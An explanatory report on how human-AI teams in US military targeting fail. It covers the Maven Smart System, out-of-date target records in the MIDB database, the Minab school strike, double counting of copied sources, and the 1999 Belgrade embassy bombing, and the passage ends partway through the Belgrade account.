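# How human-AI teams fail in military decisions: out-of-date data, opaque outputs and gaps in accountability

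## How people and software share a targeting decision

Human-AI teaming is the division of a task between people and software that sorts, ranks or predicts. In military use, the software usually narrows the options and a person decides among them. For example, an analyst now looks at the few minutes of drone video that a program has marked instead of watching hours of it, and a commander who once asked a staff for possible targets reads a list that software has helped put in order. Armed forces divide work this way to choose targets, identify aircraft, and plan operations and supply. Targeting has drawn most of the public scrutiny because a wrong decision about a target can kill civilians.

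A human-AI team can fail even when every part of it works as designed. Targeting software reads target records, which are database entries listing what a place or person is, where it is, and the supporting evidence. If a record lists a building as a barracks but the building has since become a clinic, the software will still rank it as a barracks, and an officer may approve an attack believing it is one. According to Military Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that outdated intelligence of this kind led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

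### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Both could use identical recognition code, because the difference lies in where the output goes. A program that finds tanks in drone video is decision support if it draws a box around each tank on an analyst's screen, but it is part of an autonomous weapon if it steers a drone into whatever it has boxed.

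US officials put their current targeting software in the first category. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, by CNN reporter Sean Lyngaas. Palantir, which builds the main US system, likewise says that people select and approve the targets, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), an independent study based on interviews with the system's Army users and developers, also describes it as "an AI-based decision-support system".

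The label identifies only who gives the order. How much that person knew when giving it depends on the procedure for using the software.

### The joint targeting cycle

US military doctrine organises targeting as a six-phase cycle (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Joint Publication 3-60*, 2018). The phases can overlap, and staff repeat them throughout a campaign. Four kinds of people take part. Intelligence analysts establish what a place is and what the enemy does there. Targeting officers ("targeteers" in the manual) build the case for attacking it and match it to a weapon. Military lawyers, or judge advocates, advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. The commander approves the targets or delegates the approval.

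The manual encourages commanders to automate the steps where they can, "while continuing to emphasize due diligence in analysis". It predates much of today's software. A fuller account of that software comes from CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank. Put together with Probasco's description, the two give roughly this division of labour:

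| Phase | Software | People | What passes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Commander's objectives, guidance and intent | Records the guidance and links it to later target files | The commander sets aims, priorities and criteria for identifying targets | Targeting guidance |
| 2. Target development and prioritization | Labels objects in imagery; stores a folder on each target | Analysts characterise the place, targeting officers nominate it, a board validates it | A draft list of targets in order of priority |
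| 3. Capabilities analysis | Models weapon effects and the risk to civilians nearby | Targeting officers choose suitable weapons; trained staff estimate collateral damage | Weapon options, with a damage estimate for each |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | Ranks aircraft and other strike assets by time, distance and fuel | Planners assign forces; the commander approves, rejects or changes the list | The approved list and orders to units |
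| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Shows live sensor feeds and carries the strike order | Units confirm the target's location and identity, then attack or call off | The engagement order, then mission reports |
| 6. Combat assessment | Stores damage assessments beside the imagery | Analysts judge what the strike did | A damage assessment and advice on striking again |

Most of the work of deciding what a building is happens in phase two. After someone names a place as a possible target, staff open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages containing the intelligence, planning and legal information about it. When the folder meets a set standard, the place goes on a list of candidate targets.

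Candidates may then go through two reviews. Target vetting checks whether the intelligence is accurate, for example whether a building is really what the folder describes. Validation checks whether a target of that description fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional, although their manual elsewhere describes the process as if every candidate had been vetted. A commander requests vetting for targets that carry a high risk of misdescription, or that may serve civilians as well as the military, because vetting every target would overload the intelligence agencies. Even when the agencies raise doubts, their response does not limit the commander's authority to attack. A wrong entry that looks routine can therefore miss the review meant to test its accuracy, then pass validation because the thing it describes would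 be a lawful target.

The intelligence staff keep a no-strike list alongside the target lists. It covers places that international law or the rules of engagement protect, including schools, hospitals, religious sites and embassies. Doctrine calls for updating it continuously. The list protects a school only if someone has entered the building as a school, at the right coordinates.

Target folders are long, so by phase four targeting staff have condensed each into a short brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the whole plan. The commander then approves a list, which may contain many targets. Under the manual, the intelligence agencies should have a chance to raise their concerns again at this point, especially if considerable time has passed since validation.

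Units must keep checking a target after it is approved. During phase five, they verify that a planned target is accurately located and still worth attacking, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer a lawful military objective. Targets found during the day's operations go through a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Under the manual, staff should apply the same rigour to these targets, though they may know less about them before a strike.

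### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System, the software now used in much of this cycle, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project early but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main industry partner. By May 2025 the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users, and CSIS infers from Palantir's growth claims that the number has since reached about 80,000.

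Maven first gathers data in one place. CSIS, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, took in 179 data sources in 2024. They include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models search the imagery for objects of interest and put a yellow box around each on the user's map. A human analyst is supposed to review each label.

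From there the user can stay in the same program up to the strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a boxed object, compares the aircraft or missiles within reach, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that before Maven, staff copied detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

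Software makes targeting much faster. Probasco found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the output of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting both the targets chosen and the targets dismissed. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

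CSIS judges that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but the figures it cites measure speed and staffing, not rigour. Public figures on accuracy are scarce and old. Military Times repeats Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The system has changed a great deal since, so these figures may understate its current accuracy, but they explain why the procedure requires an analyst to check every label.

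Officials' on-the-record statements about the war with Iran concern scale and speed. Breaking Defense quotes Stanley as saying that US forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Lyngaas reports that General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, told an audience at Vanderbilt University that the command had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours. His successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) includes Cooper's remarks and Stanley's description of Maven as a "single visualization tool".

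The public record is weaker on the part a large language model plays. Maven has used Anthropic's model Claude through a Palantir software layer. The best-sourced account of what such models do comes from Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who told Manson that they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and find patterns across thousands of detections. Press reports describe a larger role. Lyngaas cites unnamed sources who say that Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. Klare writes that the combined system generates lists of targets and ranks them by strategic importance, and Military Times adds that Claude drafts legal justifications for strikes, but neither article names a source for these claims. Officials told Breaking Defense that users went through 20 billion tokens (fragments of text that a language model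 reads and writes) a day. That is heavy use, but the figure is not evidence of which tasks the model performed.

The uncertainty makes it harder to work out who chose a target. An analyst who uses a model to summarise reports still chooses the target, but a model that ranks targets influences which ones a commander considers at all. It is also unclear which model will do this work in future. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk and required its own vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

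### An invented warehouse, from first image to approval

Suppose a satellite photographs a warehouse at the edge of a port town, in a country at war with the United States. The target record lists the building as a storage site for enemy rocket motors. The steps in this hypothetical case follow the doctrine, and a person can stop the process at each one.

1. Software marks six trucks at the loading dock and labels them as military vehicles. The analyst on shift can reject the label, since a civilian haulier may use the same model of truck.
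2. She opens the target folder and reads about the rocket motors. Before putting the warehouse forward she can ask for fresh imagery or for a second source, and she can decline to nominate it.
3. A targeting officer compares the coordinates with the no-strike list and finds nothing. He can still recommend vetting. If the commander agrees, the intelligence agencies examine the claim about the rocket motors, and their doubts may persuade the commander to drop the target.
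4. A validation board meets, with a military lawyer to advise it. The lawyer asks whether a store of rocket motors is a lawful objective, and it is. The board can refuse the target, or restrict how forces may attack it.
5. Specialists estimate the harm to people in the houses nearby. A high estimate can lead planners to choose a smaller weapon, or send the decision up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Here it comes out low.
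6. The commander sees the warehouse as one line in a list, with a short brief behind it, and can approve it, strike it out or send it back with questions.

After approval, the crew or the unit that launches the weapon can still call off the attack if something looks wrong.

These people work from different evidence. The analyst at the first step sees the trucks, and whoever watches the building just before the strike may see who goes in and out. The lawyer, the damage specialists and the commander, who come between them, work mainly from the folder. They can catch a bad argument for attacking a rocket store much more easily than they can discover that the building isn't one.

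A formal review step is also only a real check if the reviewer has enough time. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars and the AI Now Institute, follows another invented strike, in which an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence that a man belongs to an enemy force. He cannot check the machine translations, skips the remaining items and confirms the software's rating. The example is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how a review can remain a formal requirement when nobody has time to carry it out.

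### The same arrangement outside targeting

Air defence teams divide the work similarly. Software combines a radar track with other signals, such as a friendly aircraft's transponder reply to a coded query, and suggests an identification. An operator decides whether to fire, sometimes within seconds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept friend-or-foe transponder systems as one means of positive identification.

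Staff planning follows the same pattern, with less at stake in any single click. The U.S. Army's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* describes courses in which staff officers learn to build their own Maven tools for briefing commanders and planning battles. By September 2026 the Pentagon was also using Maven for logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Data errors can affect these plans too. If a database lists fuel at an empty depot, software may recommend a route through it and a tired officer may sign the plan.

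Most of the public evidence comes from targeting. When a strike hits the wrong building, satellites can photograph the wreckage, reporters can interview survivors, and legislators ask questions. If a bad database entry causes a supply plan to fail, the people who find out are usually military personnel, who seldom publish what they learn.

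## Target records that no longer match the world

Stale data was correct when someone recorded it but is wrong by the time someone uses it, because the world has changed. The dates of observation and use therefore both matter for every fact in a target record. Suppose an analyst correctly recorded soldiers in the barracks in 2019, and the building became a clinic in 2023. An officer who reads the unedited entry in 2026 is relying on a description that has been false for three years.

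How long a target record stays accurate depends on what it describes. A twenty-year-old entry for a railway bridge may still be right, while yesterday's position for a truck-mounted missile launcher may already be useless. The date on the file can also mislead. If a clerk fixes a spelling mistake in the barracks entry, or copies it into a new system, the computer gives it a new date even though nobody has looked at the building. To judge whether a fact may be stale, an officer needs to know when it was observed. That date is part of the data's provenance, meaning the record of where the data came from, when, and how it has been handled.

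The clinic is an easy case because all the soldiers left. If the clinic had taken only the ground floor and the soldiers had kept the upper ones, "barracks" would still be true, but the entry would omit the clinic, which matters most to a lawyer weighing an attack.

### Errors that look like stale data

If the analyst had mistaken a school for a barracks in 2019, her record would have been wrong from the day she wrote it. A second analyst looking at the same photograph might have caught that mistake, but nobody in 2019 could have found a clinic that opened in 2023. The US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 began with a mistake like the analyst's, when planners put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address.

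Data can also be missing. If nobody adds the new clinic to the no-strike list, the same move that made the barracks record out of date also leaves a gap in the list of protected sites. An officer who checks the record against the list will then find no conflict.

Whether a record is out of date depends on what an analyst uses it to establish. In a hypothetical strike described by Airwars and the AI Now Institute, software identifies a phone's user by matching its SIM card to the telephone company's registration data. Suppose the registered owner gave the phone to his brother last week. The registration still accurately records who signed up for the number, but it is out of date as a record of who carries the phone, which is what the analyst needs to know. If the owner had instead bought the phone for his brother, the registration would never have identified the person carrying it, and the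 fault would lie in the analyst's inference rather than the age of the data.

The US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 went wrong even though the operators had live video. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children, during the last days of the American evacuation. The operators followed a white car for about eight hours and mistook its driver for an Islamic State militant and the containers he loaded for explosives. He worked for a US aid organisation, and the containers most likely held water. The Pentagon admitted the mistake the following month and later disciplined nobody for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) attributes the strike to misidentification and notes that the Biden administration built up the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff in response. The operators needed someone to challenge their interpretation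 of the video, and more recent images would not have helped them.

An image classifier can also fail because the images it is used on no longer resemble those it was trained on, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. Suppose engineers train a classifier on summer photographs of military trucks, and an analyst runs it in January. Snow hides the trucks' outlines, so the classifier misses some of them and labels a few snow-covered tractors as trucks. This differs from out-of-date data because no stored fact has become false, and the July photographs are still labelled correctly. Refreshing the target database would not help, so the engineers have to add winter photographs to the training data and test the classifier again.

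According to Airwars, image-recognition networks handle context and lighting badly, among other things. Maven is reportedly less accurate in bad weather, which is consistent with this, although fog also removes detail that no training can restore.

One of these errors can lead to another. If an analyst accepts a classifier's mistaken label on a snow-covered tractor and opens a target record for a "vehicle park", the mistake enters the database. A year later, a planner may assume that the record is merely out of date and ask for a new photograph. When it shows no military vehicles, the planner may wrongly conclude that they have moved.

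### How fast records go out of date

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Assume that every site has the same small chance of changing in any year, however long it has already stood unchanged. The probability that a correct record still holds after *t* years is then

P(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ (lambda) is the yearly rate of change and e is about 2.718. Suppose about 1% of sites change each year, so λ is 0.01. After two years the probability is e^(−0.02), or 0.980, and about 20 of 1,000 records are wrong. After seven years it is e^(−0.07), or 0.932, and about 68 are wrong. The table adds longer gaps and a faster rate.

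| Years since observation | Wrong records per 1,000, at 1% a year | Wrong records per 1,000, at 5% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 | 95 |
| 7 | 68 | 295 |
| 10 | 95 | 393 |
| 20 | 181 | 632 |

Both rates are illustrations. An intelligence agency could measure the real rate by rechecking the sites in a random sample of records and counting how many records were out of date. If it rechecked 500 records from four years ago and found that 30 were out of date, the rate would be −ln(0.94)/4, or about 1.5% a year.

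In practice, sites change at different rates. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 sites change at 0.5% a year, while the other 100, which are office blocks and walled compounds, change at 5.5%. The average is still 1%. After seven years about 63 records are wrong, slightly fewer than if every site changed at 1%, but 32 of them are among the 100 faster-changing sites. A staff with little time would do well to check those 100 records first.

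The rate also varies over time. When war looks likely, armies disperse, empty their known bases and occupy new buildings, so records may decay fastest in the weeks when planners use them most. A model with a constant λ would then underestimate how many records are out of date.

In the war with Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, the Los Angeles Times reports. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. At the illustrative rate of 1% a year, a thousand ten-year-old records would include about 95 wrong ones. This is not an estimate of mistaken strikes on Iran, because the rate is invented, analysts had refreshed some of the records, and a site that changes usually doesn't become a school. It may stand empty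 or house a different military unit. But even a low rate of change can put dozens of wrong entries on a long list without anyone making a new mistake.

### MIDB and its delayed successor

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the main US store of target records, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s. A Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), describes a non-public targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. Under that doctrine, MIDB is still the authoritative source on foreign installations and forces, and the national database for target lists and no-strike lists. An outdated entry can therefore mislead both the officer who proposes a target and the officer who checks whether the site is protected.

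In *Defense Intelligence* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found MIDB "unable to meet current needs". People had to do much of the updating by hand. The database could not store everything that forces needed, and it could list an enemy's units but not track their movements. Hundreds of other military systems used its data, including the tools that staff use to build target lists.

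GAO's auditors examined the risks facing the replacement programme and how well DIA was consulting the people who would use it. Manual updating in a very large database makes stale records likely, but the auditors did not check how many target records were wrong, so their findings can't be used to estimate an error rate.

DIA began work on the replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), in 2018. It intended MARS to take in data automatically and to include public information, which MIDB did not. Future users also asked to see how activity at a facility varies over time and learn what is normal there. That feature could expose a change of use. If people arrived at a supposed barracks every morning and left at midday, except on holidays, analysts would have reason to check whether it was still a barracks.

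MARS would also change who may correct a record. MIDB's rules let only certain organisations write entries in each subject area, whereas DIA wanted to let anyone in the defence intelligence community add or update them. An analyst who noticed a new wall around part of a base could then amend the entry directly. It was unclear to GAO how DIA would check so many new entries promptly. Wider access speeds up corrections, but it lets one person's mistake reach hundreds of connected systems.

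GAO recommended only that DIA draw up a full plan for consulting users. DIA issued the plan in June 2021 and GAO closed the recommendation, but readers can infer little from this about the state of the records.

Replacing MIDB with MARS has taken far longer than DIA hoped. OODA Loop, a technology and security site, attributes the difficulty to the number of programs that depend on MIDB, since engineers must test each link before anyone can trust the new system. The Joint Staff estimated early on that modernising just three targeting systems to take full advantage of MARS would cost $155 million. Defense Daily's undated report *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* quotes the programme's chief as expecting full operation in early 2026, when MIDB would retire. In October 2024, Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational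 about a year late* also gave 2026 as the date, about a year later than originally planned. According to the Los Angeles Times, by June 2026 the armed forces were using both systems, the full transfer was years behind schedule, and authoritative target data still depended on MIDB.

DIA expected the changeover from MIDB to MARS to take several years and planned only limited software improvements to MIDB in the meantime. The delay to MARS therefore prolonged reliance on a database that DIA had decided not to modernise.

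Finishing MARS would not by itself bring old records up to date. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, also relaying CNN, names both MIDB and MARS as sources of the older intelligence on Iran. If staff copy a ten-year-old description of a building into a new system, someone still needs to check it against the building as it is now.

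Keeping target records current takes people, and the Pentagon has tended to find them late. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some target data on Syria proved to be 10 or 20 years old. Syria had been a low priority, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the system by hand. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets there, using new satellite images and other intelligence. Updating the critical information took more than a year.

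Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, blames a shortage of specialists. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of the June reporting, he says that targeting declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Counterterrorism forces often watch one suspect for days before a strike, so they have less need for a large, current file on fixed buildings. A war against a state's bases and factories depends on such a file.

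### Expiry dates and forced re-checks

An expiry date is the most direct remedy. When the observation behind a record reaches a set age, the software marks the record as out of date until someone looks at the site again. Under the decay model, if commanders will accept a probability *p* that a record has gone wrong, it should expire after −ln(1−p)/λ years. For a 2% risk, a site that changes at 1% a year needs checking about every two years, and one that changes at 5% a year needs checking about every five months. A launcher that moves once a day on average would need checking every half hour.

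A single cutoff date for the whole database would therefore be a poor rule, because analysts would recheck bridges that haven't changed in decades and still rely on month-old positions for trucks.

The United States apparently had a weak form of this remedy when it attacked Iran. Aydogan reports that, according to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts telling staff to re-verify old information, but commanders set the alerts aside. Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The sources are anonymous, and US officials neither confirmed nor denied the account. If it is right, the failure happened after the software had flagged the information as old.

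The alerts may have been easier to ignore because there were so many. If most records on a list are ten years old, most carry a warning, and the warnings don't help anyone pick out the bad ones. On the illustrative figures, a commander who dismissed every alert on a ten-year-old record would be right more than nine times in ten, but one of the cases where the commander was wrong could be a school.

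A stricter design would block an expired target from the approved list until someone supplied a new observation. Commanders reasonably object that at the start of a war, a blanket block could remove hundreds of real military targets, including missiles that might kill their own troops that night. A narrower rule could let a senior officer override the block for an urgent threat with a signed, written reason, but allow no override for a fixed building that can wait a day for a new satellite image.

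Either version depends on having enough analysts. With a two-year limit, 1,000 records require 500 reviews a year, or roughly ten a week. If analysts spread that work evenly, about 10 records would be wrong at any moment, assuming the 1% rate and reviews that catch every error. If they could review only 200 a year, each site would wait five years between reviews and about 25 records would be wrong. A database with tens of thousands of entries multiplies the work, and the North Korean effort suggests that an agency can't catch up in a few weeks once a crisis has begun.

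Analysts who couldn't check every target in Iran reportedly updated mobile and high-threat targets first and left fixed sites for later. This order makes sense for finding enemy weapons, because a launcher's position goes out of date in hours. But it is worse for protecting civilians, because a former barracks may now be a clinic full of people, while a launcher's old position may be an empty field.

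Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance the launcher has moved, and that a strike on its old position would kill one civilian on average. Suppose also that there is a 7% chance the barracks has become a clinic, where a strike would kill 100. The expected toll from stale data is 0.6 deaths for the launcher and 7 for the barracks, so the barracks record should be checked first if the aim is to spare civilians.

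A forced re-check must also require a new observation. If the review form requires only confirmation of the entry, a reviewer can reopen the old photograph, agree with it and have the entry counted as current. Several people reviewed the Minab building after an analyst noted changes there in 2019, and none of them updated the targeting database. A better form would require the date of the newest image and the name of whoever examined it, and would keep the old observation date if there was no new image.

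### Comparing records with public maps

Software can also compare a target record with other descriptions of the same place. If MIDB lists a barracks where Google Maps shows a primary school, the software sends the record to an analyst. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that such a check might catch errors, and the Pentagon launched a similar AI project in June 2026.

Such a check could be useful but tiresome. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 two-year-old records are wrong, and that the check catches 90% of the wrong records and mistakenly flags 5% of the good ones. It would flag 18 wrong records and 49 good ones.

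| | Wrong records | Good records | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Nearly three of every four flags are false alarms, even though the check correctly passes 95% of the good records. Good records outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so mistakenly flagging 5% of them produces more flags than catching most of the wrong ones. Analysts who see nearly three false alarms for each real error may start to dismiss flags after a glance, as the commanders in CNN's account dismissed the age warnings.

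The check is still useful. Analysts examine 67 records instead of 1,000, and only about 0.2% of the unflagged records are wrong, compared with 2% of all records. The flags also become more reliable as the records get older. With 68 wrong records in 1,000, the seven-year figure, the same check gives about 61 true flags and 47 false ones. Running it on the oldest files first would help analysts find more errors per hour and give them more reason to take later flags seriously.

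The 90% is the most doubtful number in the example. Public maps are detailed in rich cities but much less detailed in many of the places where armies fight. A village school may be unlabelled or missing, so finding no conflict with the map is poor evidence that no civilians are there. An army that knew its enemy consulted these maps could also deliberately label its own barracks as a school, which is a good reason for a flag to prompt an analyst's review instead of automatically deleting the target. Planners would also have to use a downloaded copy of the map, with its own expiry date, because sending target coordinates to a public website could reveal where they meant to strike.

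The US military has adopted something similar since the Minab strike. Before the strike, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. Staff who believed the software was checking the age of the data had less reason to check it themselves. Palantir maintains that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. Since the strike, it has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times the feature had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it can't be compared with the example above without a count of the false alarms and missed errors.

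The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a second-hand account of a Bloomberg report from September 2026, adds that Central Command now uses more public information about civilian activity near targets and has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. It also reports that Maven can flag an outdated entry but can't correct it in the authoritative databases. An analyst may see the flag, confirm that the barracks is now a clinic and take it off that day's list. Unless someone also corrects MIDB, a planner who opens the record through another program next month will still see the building listed as a barracks.

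## Why later checks miss a wrong record

Software and staff copy, combine and shorten a target record several times between the database and the strike. At each step somebody could notice that the record is wrong, but the step can also remove details that would make a reader suspicious, mainly the date of the observation, its source and any caveat from the analyst who made it. Later reviewers then rely on the same bare entry and can all miss the same error, which is called a common-cause error.

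### From the database to the strike report

In the earlier example, an analyst correctly recorded a building as a barracks in 2019, and it became a clinic in 2023. Her entry might read, "Probable barracks. Soldiers seen in satellite images, March 2019. Interior not confirmed." In 2026, a planner at another headquarters starts work on a list of targets.

The planner imports the entry into a targeting program. If that program has fields for a building's type and coordinates but none for remarks or the date of observation, it keeps only "barracks" and the coordinates, and gives them today's date. A mark of approval may be more likely than a caveat to stay with the entry. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), MIDB identifies some entries as finished intelligence, meaning approved experts have validated them. The mark shows that an expert once accepted the entry,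 but a hurried planner can easily take it to mean that the entry is still true.

Corrections spread more slowly than copies of a record. Under the same standards, users who aren't allowed to edit an MIDB entry have to send a change request for review. Even after someone corrects the barracks entry, each program that holds a copy has to import the entry again.

Next, software matches the entry with other data about the same place. It may find a list of garrisons that another staff compiled from the 2019 entry, so the planner sees two documents that agree. The label also affects how people interpret new data. Drone video of minibuses arriving at eight each morning could show clinic staff coming to work, but an analyst who finds it filed under "barracks" may think it shows a change of guard.

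Fusion software then combines the matched items into one estimate, such as "military, 98%". This replaces the analyst's "probable" with an undated percentage, and the planner may have to open several windows to see what went into it.

Software that ranks the candidates by confidence can place old entries too high. Other staffs have had seven years to copy the 2019 barracks entry into their own lists, so it can appear better supported than a real barracks that a single drone found last week.

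A staff officer or a language model then writes a two-line summary for the commander: "Barracks. Three sources." The summary is too short to include "interior not confirmed". In Airwars's fictional strike, the software writes the intelligence report after the analyst has skipped some of the evidence, and the command quickly approves it. Such a report can include the analyst's conclusion but omit the fact that he skipped evidence.

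The strike package, the set of orders and data that tells a unit what to hit, when and with which weapon, is even shorter. A missile crew can confirm that the weapon is going to the ordered coordinates, but may have no way to see what the building there is used for. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) raises the possibility that software "laundered" the old label on the Minab school into a strike package in this way, but notes that officials think AI is unlikely to have caused the error.

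After the strike, another analyst compares images from before and after and reports that the barracks is destroyed. He has assessed the damage but taken the building's identity from the file. His report is official and includes new imagery, so anyone who searches the folder next year will find a 2026 document that calls the building a barracks. If the rubble contains no weapons, he may infer that the soldiers had left in time. A planner may then view the house next door with more suspicion because it stands beside a "confirmed" barracks.

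The original error is therefore harder to find after the strike than before. An army could avoid this by having the assessor describe the building from the images before seeing its label in the target record, and by treating any mismatch between the description and the label as a possible mistaken strike.

### Counting one source three times

The inflated percentage in the fusion step comes from a simple mistake in probability. Suppose that before looking at any source, a planner thinks the building is equally likely to be military or civilian. Suppose also that each of three sources labels it "military", and that each source is four times as likely to give that label to a military building as to a civilian one. If the sources are independent, the planner can multiply:

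1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64

The odds are 64 to 1 that the building is military, a probability of 64/65, or about 98%.

If the second and third sources copied the first, they will label the building "military" whenever the first does, whether it is a barracks or a clinic. The copies therefore leave the odds that it is military at 4 to 1, or 80%. Among 100 buildings with this evidence, a planner who trusts the software would expect one or two to be civilian, when the true number is about 20.

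Double counting also makes it harder for new evidence to change the result. If a new photograph favours "civilian" by 10 to 1, a planner who starts from the correct odds of 4 to 1 that the building is military ends at 4 to 10, a 29% chance, and would presumably stop. Starting from the inflated odds of 64 to 1, the planner ends at 6.4 to 1, an 86% chance, and may dismiss the same photograph as an oddity.

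Engineers can prevent some of this double counting by giving each observation an identifier that stays with every copy. The software then counts "satellite images, March 2019" once, however many documents repeat it. Where the identifier is missing, a cautious program would treat agreeing sources as one source. Three independent sources would then give 80% confidence instead of 98%, and staff would need to do more work to confirm some real military targets. The extra work seems justified for buildings where civilians may be present.

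### Adding reviewers who read the same file

Shared sources weaken human review in the same way. Suppose a list contains 20 wrong records, the number the decay model gave for 1,000 records after two years. A reviewer who catches 90% of them leaves 2. A second reviewer who catches 90% of the remainder leaves 0.2 on average, or one wrong record for every five such lists.

The second figure assumes that the second reviewer is just as good at finding the errors that the first one missed. If both work from the target folder, some errors will be invisible to both, because nothing in the folder contradicts them. Let β (beta) be the share of errors of this kind, and suppose that each reviewer still catches 90% of the others. After two reviews, the number of wrong records left is

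20 × [β + (1 − β) × 0.01]

With β at 0.3, about 6 records remain, roughly 30 times as many as simple multiplication gives. All these numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

| Share of errors invisible to every reviewer | Wrong records after one review | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
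| 0.5 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |

When β is 0.3, a third reviewer finds about one more wrong record in every eight lists. With a source that lowers β to 0.1, the two existing reviewers would find about four more in each list.

An army could test whether its reviewers miss the same errors by planting known errors in a practice database. If two reviewers each miss 37 of 100 errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss about 14 of the same errors. If both miss 31 of the same errors, their misses are not independent. The errors would have to be in the database itself, so that every document drawn from it repeats them. An error in only one document would be too easy to find.

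### The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring at least 20 other people. The crew had orders to destroy the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which handled military purchasing.

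George Tenet, then director of the CIA, gave the fullest official account in his testimony to the House intelligence committee, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). Pickering, the under secretary of state who presented the American findings to Beijing, gives more detail on the maps and databases in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999).

The air campaign had lasted longer than Washington hoped, and commanders wanted more targets. In March, CIA officers began to consider the directorate. The agency did not normally assemble target packages by itself and had no written guidelines for doing so. The officers had a street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April they consulted three maps, none of which showed the directorate.

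One officer therefore estimated the position from other addresses. The maps showed two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east, on streets whose numbering was known. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and carried the house numbers across. Soldiers learn this technique for finding an approximate position in the field. In a city it works only if parallel streets are numbered in the same sequence, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. Some of those assumptions were false in New Belgrade. The lines led to a building about 300 metres from the directorate.

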